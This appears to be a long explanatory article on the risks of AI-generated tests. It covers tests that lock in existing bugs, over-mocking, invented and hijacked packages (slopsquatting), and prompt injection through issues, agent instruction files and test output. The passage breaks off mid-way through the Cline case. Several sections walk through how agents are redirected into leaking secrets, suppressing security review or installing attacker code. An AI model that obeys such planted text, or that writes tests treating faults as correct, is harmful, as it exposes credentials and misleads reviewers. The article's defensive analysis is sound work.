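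Cai and colleagues sorted 185 of the failures by hand. Only 13 involved a nonexistent name, while another 51 failed to compile for other reasons, such as a missing import. In 34 cases, the test expected the wrong output or exception. The largest single group, with 46 cases, ran without errors but left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. For example, a test of the discount function at a price of 100 would miss the bug, because the faulty function correctly returns 80 at that price.

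Nine tests matched the model's own incorrect fix. In the shop example, a model might wrongly change the function to divide the price by 1.2, which turns 50 into about 41.67, and then write a test that expects 41.67. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as a good test would. A developer who looks only at those two results would think the bug was gone.

Each model gave one answer and had no tools. An agent that can run the compiler would repair many of the 64 tests that didn't compile, but the compiler wouldn't help it fix the 46 that missed the bug, because those tests pass. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones probably do better, but a compiler should still catch only some of their errors.

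### Tests that record the fault

The test that expects 30 is the most troublesome of the four because it passes now but will fail when someone fixes the fault. A regression test records how software currently behaves, so that it fails if a later change breaks something. If the current behavior is already wrong, the test records the wrong result as the expected one. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often models write such tests.

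The study used 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). A program then made small changes to the functions each pull request had modified, such as swapping an arithmetic operator or altering a constant. This produced 60,780 faulty versions, called mutants.

Charoosaei and colleagues kept only mutants that the project's own tests missed, which leaves faults that developers could plausibly have merged. They also required that a language model could write a test that caught the mutant in at most eight attempts, which removes changes that make no observable difference to the program.

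Next, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request, the faulty new code, and the difference between them, but not the correct version. It had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed on the faulty code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed at the end, which ordinary tools throw away. They ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code and sorted the tests by the two outcomes.

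| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The exact shares are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for SciPy's 16.9% runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. It is much more certain that fault-enforcing tests were the more common kind, because in each project their whole interval lies above the one for fault-revealing tests. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

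In one example from SciPy, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected this error. A person would probably find it strange that a function's default settings don't work, but the test passed, so the tool had no basis for rejecting it. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests similarly expected an exception.

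In the table, 8% to 17% of tests enforced a fault, but every test in the study was written for code that contained one. The share of all generated tests would be lower, because a test can't enforce a fault that isn't there. If one pull request in ten had a fault of this kind and the rates carried over, about 1% to 2% of all generated tests would enforce one, which is still a lot for a project that merges thousands of tests a year.

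#### What happens to these tests later

Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through the projects' later pull requests, putting the same fault back into each new version of the code. At the last pull request, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still passed with their fault present. Almost all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. A generated test came to detect its fault in only seven cases, all in pandas.

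This persistence is partly due to the design. The faults never existed in the real projects, so no user complained about them and no developer looked for them. In the shop, by contrast, a customer who pays $180 for a $200 coat with 20 percent off will notice that the price should have been $160.

How often the projects' own tests exposed such faults is a better indication of how long they could last. Developers kept adding tests during the period, and one of their tests failed on the fault at some later pull request in 36.3% of cases in SciPy, 7.6% in pandas and 6.1% in Qiskit. A project that relies on its ordinary tests may therefore take a long time to find these faults.

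When a developer corrects the discount function, the test that expects 30 fails. The developer then has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong, perhaps months after anyone last looked at the code. An agent told to keep all tests passing might undo the correction.

Finally, Charoosaei and colleagues tested whether faults accumulate. Their simulation stepped through a project's history and added a randomly chosen fault and its test wherever it could, until the code held as many as 24 faults. Interference between faults made tests fail in only 55 of 44,974 test runs, and at the end the tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The projects' own tests caught at least 30.3% of the faults in SciPy, 13.8% in Qiskit and 21.0% in pandas. Some further failures appeared only with all the faults present, so the true figures could be as high as 57%, 34% and 41%. Charoosaei and colleagues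 describe the simulation as a deliberately adverse stress test, not a model of how real faults accumulate.

#### How far the results carry over

The study's main limitation is that it used injected faults. A swapped operator imitates the shop's bug fairly well, but many real bugs come from a forgotten case or a misunderstood requirement, which a program that makes one small change at a time can't easily imitate. Charoosaei and colleagues checked the fault-revealing tests by hand and found that many caught obvious, unrealistic faults, so they think the 2.4% to 4.8% is probably optimistic.

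It's harder to say whether the fault-enforcing share would rise or fall with real bugs. But the paper cites an earlier experiment on small functions in which writing the tests from faulty code cut fault detection from 25% to about 14%, so the basic effect doesn't depend on this one design.

The other limit is that the study tested only one small model. A stronger model might identify an error from a default call as a fault, but it might also be better at following the instruction to produce a passing test, which on faulty code means writing a test that treats the fault as correct. The study can't show which effect is larger.

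### Do agents use too many mocks?

A mock can hide a fault even when the test's expected value is right. The shop's mock hides one if the real database stores the discount as 0.20.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

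These figures don't show that the agents' tests are worse, because Hora and Robbes didn't measure whether the tests found bugs or whether a real component would have worked in place of each mock. A mock is often the right choice, for example when the test would otherwise charge a real credit card.

The comparison also mixes different projects, and agents may do more of their work in projects that use many mocks. Within the same repositories, the gap is smaller. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the typical share was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible. In those with at least 50 agent commits, it was 36% against 28%, which they classify as a small effect.

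Part of the remaining gap may exist because agents add new tests more often, as Milanese and colleagues found, and new tests are more likely than edits to existing tests to need a new mock. Hora and Robbes counted a commit if it introduced at least one new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so a commit with one mock counts the same as one with fifty. The "other" commits probably also include some that people wrote with an AI tool and didn't label.

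Language models can apparently generate tests without heavy mocking. In the Java experiment by Wang and colleagues, none of the tests that the tool kept used a mocking framework in 13 of the 14 projects, and 2.9% did in the remaining project. Instructions may also help. The browser-use project instructs agents never to mock anything except the language model, and Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which appear to break the rule.

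### Which defenses work against which failure

The most common defense is to run each generated test and discard or repair the ones that fail. This works well against invented names. In the regression study, only 249 of 16,416 tests failed to import or load after the repair rounds, although Python reports some missing names only when it reaches the line that uses them. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 178 publications in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* and similarly concluded that feedback from compilers and test runs helps make tests executable, but that its effect on correct oracles and on finding faults varies from study to study.

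The drawback is that the filter removes every test that fails on the current code, including the one that expects 40. Applied to the figures from Charoosaei and colleagues, it would discard all the fault-revealing tests and keep all the fault-enforcing ones, which would then make up 21% of the remaining tests in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

They suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible fault in the code. In their data, between 11% and 14% of the failing tests revealed the planted fault, so a developer would read seven to nine failures to find one. That would be worth the time for a bug that the project's own tests had missed. But all of this code was faulty. If only one pull request in ten had a fault and the share of invalid tests stayed the same, the developer would read more than 60 failures for each real fault. Few people would keep that up, so the approach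 needs a quick way to sort the failures first.

#### Mutation testing

Mutation testing uses the same kind of planted faults to judge tests. A tool makes many small changes to the code and counts how many make at least one test fail. If the tool changes the minus in the discount function to a plus, the function returns 70 for a price of 50. The test that checks only that the function returns a result still passes, which shows that it is nearly useless.

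The test that expects 30 fails, as it should, and gets full credit. Mutation testing therefore measures how sensitive a test is to code changes and does not protect against fault-enforcing tests. High mutation scores in research papers call for the same caution. In *Hallucination to Consensus*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their tests caught 98.0% of the planted changes on one benchmark, but they took the expected values for that measurement from the code's own behavior.

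#### Written descriptions and second opinions

The 30 and the 40 differ because they come from different sources, so the most direct remedy is to take expected values from a description of what the program should do. Xu and colleagues built a system that does this after drafting tests from the code, which may be faulty. Three copies of a reasoning model check each expected value against requirements drawn from a plain-language description of the program, then another model weighs their arguments and corrects the value if necessary.

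On medium-difficulty programs from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, 93.0% of the resulting oracles were correct when the code was correct, and 91.1% were correct when Xu and colleagues planted faults in it. A drop this small is consistent with the system basing its oracles on the description rather than the code.

They also measured how much the discussion among the three copies contributed. The table gives the share of correct oracles on correct code.

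| Benchmark | No discussion | Majority vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalJava | 82.4% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| LeetCode, medium | 85.5% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| LeetCode, hard | 82.7% | 87.7% | 89.4% |

On HumanEvalJava, the discussion cut the share of wrong oracles from 17.6% to 9.0%. A simple vote achieved most of that improvement. The copies clearly disagreed in more than 70% of cases. Such disagreement helps expose a random mistake by one copy, because the others are unlikely to make the same one. But if all three misread the description in the same way, neither a vote nor a discussion will reveal the error. Mughal and Bilal similarly rank agreement among several programs by the same model as weaker support than agreement with an independently written program.

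The shop should expect less than 90%, because HumanEvalJava and LeetCode consist of short, self-contained exercises with clear descriptions. Real projects have descriptions that are vague, out of date or missing, and adding more models can't recover a rule that nobody wrote down. But the experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. A description still seems to be the best defense against the test that expects 30. It could also help sort failing tests with little effort, since a failure matters more when the description supports the expected value.

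#### Human review

A human reviewer can in principle catch all four failures, but it's hard to say how often reviewers do. Mughal and Bilal list human review among the methods in 11 of their 83 studies but don't give a rate at which reviewers find bad oracles. Duma and colleagues also found a recorded human review for only about 16% of agents' pull requests.

Charoosaei and colleagues advise reviewers to check expected values against the specification or the pull request description, not the program's output. A reviewer who runs the discount function, sees 30 and accepts the test because it also expects 30 repeats the model's mistake. Working out 20 percent off 50 by hand takes a few seconds, but the same check for a numerical routine in SciPy may need an expert.

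Mughal and Bilal recommend stating the source of every oracle plainly, which would make tests easier to review. An agent could add a short comment to each expected value. For example, a reviewer could check a 40 marked "From the description: 20 percent off 50" against the description, and would know from "copied from current output" next to a 30 that nobody had checked that value yet.

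## What can go wrong when a generated test installs software?

When the agent installs the packages that the shop's tests need, it puts strangers' code on the same machine as the publishing token, and some of that code can run before the first test starts.

### When outside code runs

Some packages run code during installation. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets a package include install scripts that run automatically. Python's installer, pip, can also run a package's build code if it downloads source code instead of a ready-built file. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) summarizes the security company Qualys's analysis of a campaign that hit 639 versions of 323 npm packages. Install scripts searched for GitHub tokens and cloud keys and collected them even when the user cancelled the installation after a script had started.

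Other malicious packages run their code when a program imports them, rather than at installation. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes one such package, which had millions of recorded downloads and needed no install script.

A test runner can also load code that the test file doesn't reference. pytest, a widely used Python testing tool, searches the installed packages for plugins and loads them before it runs any tests. A plugin can change which tests run and how pytest reports the results, so a hostile one could turn a failure into a pass. It could also steal the shop's token. The plugin might be installed as a dependency of another package, and a reviewer who reads only the test file wouldn't know it was there.

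### Five ways to get the wrong code

Bajaj and Khetan report a single detection rate for malicious dependency calls, but at least five different problems could fall under that heading.

| Problem | What happens in the shop | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | The model names a money package that has never existed | Register the name |
| Misspelled package (typosquatting) | The agent leaves a letter out of a real package's name | Register the misspelling |
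| Confused internal name (dependency confusion) | The installer fetches a public package with the same name as one of the shop's private packages | Learn the private name and register it publicly |
| Outdated version | The model asks for a version it saw in training, which has a known flaw | Exploit the flaw |
| Taken-over package | The agent asks for the right package and gets a release that an intruder published | Steal the maintainer's account or token |

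Invented and misspelled names overlap, since a model's invention is often very close to a real name.

### How slopsquatting works

A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that doesn't exist. Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that models are known to invent.

The attacker asks models many ordinary programming questions and checks which packages in the answers are missing from the registry. Then the attacker picks a name that comes up often and publishes a malicious package under it. Weeks later, the shop's agent works on a similar problem, produces the same name and runs the install command. The installation succeeds, and the attacker's code runs in the same environment as the publishing token.

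The attacker needs no contact with the shop or the company behind the model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address register a package, and that neither reviews first uploads. Collecting the names is also cheap. Churilov's experiment, with about 200,000 answers from five models, cost an estimated $1,160.

The attack works only if models invent the same package names repeatedly. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) found that they often do. When the researchers repeated a prompt ten times, about 45% of the invented names came back every time, and about 60% came back at least once. Across 16 models, they collected 205,474 different invented names. About 5% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with about 21% for open models.

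#### The 2026 measurement

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers, half for Python and half for JavaScript. In November, Churilov checked the package names in the answers against the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two separate lookups failed on two occasions at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also used the packages' creation dates to find names that someone had registered only after the model wrote them.

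| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Python answers only | JavaScript answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

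If the shop's agent generated 1,000 files at the rates in the third column, about 22 to 34 would name a missing package. The shop writes Python, so 39 to 59 is a better estimate. GPT-5.4-mini's low share of answers with an invented package is misleading because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. About 3.1% of its usable answers contained an invented package.

Results may be better for test files, since most tests rely on a few well-known tools. The models also had no access to a package registry, and stronger models have come out since.

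Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison probably favors the newer models, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list the packages its code needed and to recommend others, while Churilov counted only the imports and install commands in a single answer. Models invent more packages when asked for them. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found that GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate for Python rose from 8.4% on plain questions to 37.1% when the prompt requested a package.

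All five models invented 104 of the same package names, and 54 of these differ by a single character from a registered package. An attacker who registered one of the 104 could reach users of four companies' models. The registries block some of these names, though. PyPI's security team said its rules left only 41 of the Python names on Churilov's earlier, longer list open to registration.

### How dangerous are invented names?

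A missing package becomes dangerous only when someone registers its name. Before that, the install command fails, and the agent reads the error and tries something else.

Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. One of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve such names, so some of the 22 are probably harmless.

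Churilov's list of names that all the models invented was accidentally public from the end of April until November, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. In the main comparison, people registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. The 95% interval rules out an increase in the registration rate of more than 2.5 percentage points from publication. But few people may have seen the list, since the archived copy had only 20 downloads. A list that circulated among criminals could have a larger effect.

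At least 23 package names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. The attackers may have chosen those names to exploit people's typing errors rather than models' suggestions.

If 1.1% of invented names get registered within six months, roughly one in 1,500 to 2,400 of the shop's generated Python files names a package that somebody has since created. Most of those packages may be harmless. The estimate assumes that rare and common names are equally likely to be registered, but a careful attacker would choose common ones. Still, slopsquatting looks like a real but so far small risk.

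### When attackers take over a genuine package

Attackers can reach far more machines by taking over a package that people already use. Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests, has more than 100 million downloads a week. In late March 2026, attackers compromised the npm account of a lead maintainer and published two malicious versions, as SecurityWeek reports. According to The Hacker News (2026), these versions pulled in a second package that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

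The malicious versions were available for only a few hours. In that time, a CI job that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran one of them. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software, but it revoked the signing certificate.

Axios usually gets about 600,000 downloads an hour. Many of those would have been for older, safe versions, but a package with an invented name is unlikely to come close to that number. A generated test could also have installed the backdoor even if the model got the package name right.

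Takeovers were common in 2026. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* describes information-stealing malware that spread through compromised GitHub accounts in August. In October, attackers used a leaked key to steal GitHub tokens from LiteLLM, a Python library for working with language models, and published a malicious release on PyPI. The release stole credentials and installed a backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

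Agents are probably more exposed to such attacks than developers who keep one installation for months. An agent that builds a fresh environment for every task downloads its packages again each time, so it is more likely to download one during the few hours when a malicious version is available.

### Invented repositories and skills

Tests sometimes need more than packages. The shop's agent might download a repository of sample orders, or install a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability. The agent can get the names of repositories and skills wrong too.

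Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the commands to download projects from GitHub. They gave only each project's name, so the models had to supply the owner's. The models got the address wrong 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects created in 2025, but 0.9% of the time for five projects from 2013 to 2018, presumably because they had seen the older addresses in training. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the owner they named didn't exist, so an attacker could have registered the account.

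The researchers then registered the most common wrong address for one project and put a harmless copy of the project there. On their own test machine, they replaced files in the downloaded copy with hostile ones. In 20% to 65% of trials across six coding assistants, the assistant fetched the planted repository and then ran the attacker's script or followed the attacker's instructions. Some assistants did this right after the download, while others did it only after a harmless follow-up question about how to run the project.

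For skills, the rates were 40% to 100% across three personal assistants, partly because the assistants dropped words from the names. When users asked for "skill vetter", a popular tool for checking other skills, the assistants tried to install "vetter", a name nobody had registered, in 38 of 40 attempts.

These rates are imprecise because each comes from only 20 trials for repositories or 10 for skills. Four successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 42%, and ten out of ten with a rate as low as 72%. The project was also a favorable case for the attacker, since five of the six models gave the same wrong address for it in 76% to 87% of their answers. The experiment shows convincingly that the attack works, but the shop can't use it to estimate how often the attack would succeed on an ordinary project.

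When one assistant produced an address, the address was correct 93.4% of the time if the assistant had searched the web first and 0.9% of the time if it had not. Some of this difference may come from which models and prompts led to a search, but looking up an owner's name is clearly better than guessing it.

An agent can also find an unclaimed package name in documentation, without inventing one itself. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names in files that 120 domains publish for AI agents to read. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted the researchers' server less than an hour after they registered one such package name.

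### Eleven threats in generated code and CI files

Li and Gao sent 439,138 prompts to four models and looked for eleven threats in the code and CI configuration files the models returned. A CI plugin is a reusable step someone else has written for a CI job. It runs on the runner, so a hostile one may be able to access the same secrets as the tests.

| Threat | What the model writes | Rate across the four models |
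|---|---|---|
| Invented package | A package that doesn't exist | 33.0–52.8% |
| Invented domain | A web address whose domain is unregistered | 1.7–3.4% |
| Invented GitHub account | A repository under an account that nobody owns | 5.8–18.0% |
| Invented CI plugin | A plugin that doesn't exist | 70.3–96.0% |
| Invented plugin version | A real plugin with a nonexistent version | 2.2–9.1% |
| Reused plugin version | A version label that can later point to different code | Fewer than 20 cases |
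| Vulnerable web component | A version with a known flaw | 4.6–7.0% |
| Vulnerable CI configuration | A file that lets outsiders run commands | 0.1–2.2% |
| Missing web component | A file that is no longer at its address | 13.3–23.3% |
| Deprecated package | A package that its owner has abandoned | 2.6–4.7% |
| Redirected CI plugin | A plugin's old address, which an attacker might claim | 0.4–0.6% |

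A vulnerable CI configuration might copy a pull request's title into a command. A stranger could then put their own command in the title, and the runner would execute it.

The rates are mostly useful as evidence that each threat occurs, because the models tested (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1) are several generations old. The package rate is also high because it averages four kinds of prompts, two of which explicitly asked for packages.

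The figure for CI plugins probably counts each distinct plugin once. Nearly every CI file uses the same few standard plugins, so the share of invented plugins in an average file should be much smaller. But between 15% and 35% of the accounts behind the missing plugins could be taken over. The risk seems worth measuring again with current models, since checking only packages would miss it.

### Which defenses help?

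The next table compares the main defenses. Its second column covers only invented and misspelled names that an attacker has already registered, because an unregistered name just causes an error.

| Defense | Invented or misspelled name | Confused internal name | Outdated version | Taken-over package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed version with checksum | Only if the first download was safe | Only if the first download was safe | No, and it can keep the flaw in place | Yes, if the shop fixed the version before the takeover |
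| Approved list | Yes | Yes, if it also fixes the source | Yes, if someone keeps it current | Only with fixed versions |
| Waiting period | Only for recent packages | Only for recent packages | No, and it can delay the repair | Yes, if someone finds the malware in time |
| No install scripts | In part | In part | No | In part |
| Constrained decoding | Only with an approved list | Only with an approved list | No | No |

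#### Checking that a package exists

A registry lookup can detect invented package names that nobody has registered, but every malicious package in the registry will pass it. When pip and npm try to install a package, they already perform this lookup. Checking separately beforehand lets the agent avoid a failed command. It can also keep a missing name out of the project's files, where it could remain until an attacker registers it.

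A generated test can also install a harmless package that is the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper gave as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, a tool for formatting text tables that was last released in 2012. Someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs `tabula-py`.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports that 90 of the 179 flags its detector raised were for names that exist on PyPI. This probably overstates the problem. The detector reads import statements, and at least 54 of the 90 flags were for names such as `PIL` and `faiss`, which are correct in an import statement even though the packages to install have other names (Pillow and faiss-cpu). Much of the flagged code may therefore have been fine. The problem arises when an agent sees the error "No module named PIL" and tries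 to install a package called `PIL`.

Their detector checks a package's details as well as whether it exists, but 82% of its signal comes from the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, both of which an attacker can fake. Spracklen and colleagues warn that attackers can also build convincing documentation and repositories around a malicious package.

#### Fixed versions and waiting periods

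A checksum is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The shop can record the version and checksum of each package it uses:

```text
pytest==8.4.2 --hash=sha256:<checksum of the file the shop checked>
```

If the file on PyPI differs from the one the shop checked, pip will not install it. A project that had pinned its version of Axios before the takeover would have kept using the safe one. *Pin GitHub Actions Deps to Avoid Axios Supply Chain Attacks*, a summary of the OpenAI incident, attributes the incident to a reference that could move to new code and the lack of a waiting period for new releases. The version labels of CI plugins can also move to new code, so the shop should refer to a plugin by its commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code.

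A checksum proves only that a file hasn't changed. If the agent chooses a malicious package and records its checksum, pip will install the same malware every time. Pinned versions also go out of date, so someone has to update them when a flaw becomes known.

A waiting period blocks releases newer than a set age, such as three days. It would have stopped the Axios attack, because the malicious versions disappeared within hours. But it works only if somebody else finds the malware first, and it does little against an invented package name that an attacker registered months ago. It also delays security fixes, so the team needs a way to make exceptions.

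#### Install scripts and proof of origin

Turning off install scripts blocks malware that runs only during installation, including the scripts in the campaign that Trent describes. The benefit for testing is limited because a test usually imports its packages seconds after the agent installs them, so malware in the ordinary code would still run. Some legitimate packages also need their install scripts.

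Registries can also show provenance, a signed record of where a release came from. It helps against impostors but not against someone who controls the real publisher's account. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland points out that provenance would have confirmed the real maintainer's identity in the Axios case. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a compromised npm package that carried valid provenance.

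#### Making the model invent fewer names

Several methods try to stop the model from inventing packages. One looks up relevant packages and adds them to the prompt. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that this reduced the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, while one method that changed how the models choose words raised it to 32.3%. Li and Gao asked GPT-4o-mini to confirm that each package existed and then rewrite its code, which cut the rate from about 7.5% to 3.6%.

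Constrained decoding can bring the rate to zero. A language model writes a package name in small pieces. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that watches for install commands and blocks any piece that can't lead to a name on a given list. None of the five models tested could then name a missing package in an install command, and generation took 7% to 28% longer.

The zero follows from the design, so it is little evidence of safety. A list of everything on PyPI includes whatever malware is there at the time. The method can also push a model that was about to invent a name toward a real but unsuitable package, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens. Their test of general coding ability showed no loss, as expected, since the software acts only on install commands. So far the method covers only pip commands in chat answers, not requirements files,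 CI configurations or agents. It also needs access to the model's word selection process, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

#### Approved lists

An approved list is probably the best defense against invented names, because the runner can then install only packages that someone has checked, whatever the model writes. The shop could run its own registry and block access to the public ones, which would also prevent the runner from installing a public package that has the same name as an internal one. Spracklen and colleagues note that such a registry is only as good as the checks on its packages.

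The main drawback is the work of checking new packages. For tests this should be manageable, because most new tests can use tools the project already has. If the shop's agent asks for a new package for handling money, a person can spend ten minutes reviewing it, or tell the agent to use Python's built-in decimal module. A person who has to approve one new package a month is also more likely to pay attention than one who sees a permission prompt every few minutes.

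With fixed versions, checksums and a short waiting period, the list would guard against most of the attacks described here. It could still let through a malicious update that nobody notices for weeks, so what a package can reach once it runs also matters. Trent advises teams that find a malicious package to treat the runner as breached. Removing the package doesn't undo the theft of a token, so the shop would have to cancel its publishing token and issue a new one, even if every test had passed.

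## How can text in a repository redirect the agent that runs the tests?

Text is easier for an attacker to deliver than a malicious package, which has to reach the shop's runner before it can do anything. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, and the agent may read it. If the text gets the agent to run the attacker's command, the result is much the same as with a malicious package.

### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

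A language model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent starts that sequence by joining the system prompt, any skills or rules the user has configured, and the user's request. The agent appends whatever it reads later, such as an issue or the output of a command. Markers can show where each part came from, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight, but nothing forces the model to treat an issue only as data.

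Ordinary software can enforce such a rule. When the shop's checkout code looks up a customer by name, it can send the database a fixed command and the name separately, so that the database never executes the name, whatever it contains. A model, however, uses the same mechanism to interpret commands and data.

An agent that ignored every instruction in a repository would also be fairly useless. If the shop's README says to start a test database before running the tests, the agent should do that, even though the developer never mentioned it. So the agent has to judge which instructions serve the developer, and the attacker tries to write an instruction that appears to serve the developer.

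Testing agents mostly face indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read while working for somebody else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model, for example into a customer service chatbot. This table lists the channels through which indirect injection reaches testing agents.

| Channel | Who can write there | When a testing agent reads it |
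|---|---|---|
| Issues and their comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | When it looks for the bug a test should reproduce |
| Pull request titles and descriptions | Any contributor | When it tests a proposed change |
| Code comments | Contributors, and authors of copied code | When it reads the function under test |
| README and other documentation | Maintainers, and authors of outside documentation | When it sets up the project |
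| Instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md | Maintainers, but also contributors in their own pull requests | Before it starts the task |
| Dependency files and package descriptions | Contributors and package authors | When it installs software |
| Test output and error logs | Anyone whose code or data affects the output | When it works out why a test failed |

Test output is an easily overlooked route for prompt injection. Suppose a customer types an instruction for AI agents into the delivery notes of a real order, and a test later loads that order. If the test fails and the error message prints the order, the agent's loop passes the customer's text to the model, even though the customer has never contributed to the repository.

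Instruction files may be the most dangerous channel. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks against agents in real GitHub CI jobs. When a stranger's pull request adds an instruction file, the job copies the proposed version of the project onto the runner, and the agent's software loads the file as if the project's owner had written it. This worked on seven of the nine models tested. Those seven were also given the same attacks in the pull request's description, and in 10 of 14 comparisons the attack worked through the file but not through the description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files, but each attack was run only five times, and five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 43%.

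#### Hostile code in test files

A repository can also contain hostile code, which can do harm without influencing the model if the agent runs it. In 20 real projects, Zhu and colleagues planted code that sends out a secret, then gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of tasks. The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, compared with 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

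The agent also warned the user less often when it ran tests (about 8% of runs) than when it set up the project (31%). In one pair of runs on the Axios library, it noticed a suspicious install script during setup, but when asked to run the tests, it treated a poisoned test file as part of the test infrastructure and executed it. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run.

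A developer who ran the same tests by hand would have leaked the secret too, so the 45.5% figure doesn't show that agents are worse than people. But people who delegate the job probably expect the agent to check the tests before running them.

### When an injection becomes costly

A planted instruction does little harm if the agent can't do much. Isbarov and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make injection dangerous: the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can communicate with the outside. Powerful tools add to the danger, since a command line often gives the agent access to data that nobody meant it to have.

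The shop's agent meets all three conditions. It reads customers' issues, it uses a runner that holds the publishing token, and it can post comments or download packages. Removing any one of these would stop a stranger from stealing the token through an issue.

It would not necessarily protect the pass or fail verdict. In another of Isbarov and colleagues' attacks, a pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that excluded such flaws from review. Claude followed the file and didn't report the flaw, though it had reported it without the file. The attack needed neither a secret nor a command line. A similar file in the shop could exclude price calculations from review, and the test that expects 30 would then pass review.

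### How an issue title led to a tampered release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a CI workflow that ran Claude Opus 4.5 on each new issue to sort it and draft a first response. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, which put the issue's title directly into the prompt, and the agent could run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from there to Cline's users. Each step relied on trust that somebody had misplaced:

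1. The agent trusted the title. In Khan's own copy of the project, a title that presented a package as a necessary tool got Claude to install it in every attempt.
2. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline's repository but could lead to code in an attacker's copy of it. An install script then ran before the model could inspect anything.
3. The sorting job had few rights of its own, but it shared a cache with the job that published nightly versions. A cache holds files that CI jobs reuse to save time, so an intruder in the first job could plant files for the second to load.
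4. The nightly job held publishing tokens, which also worked for Cline's regular releases.

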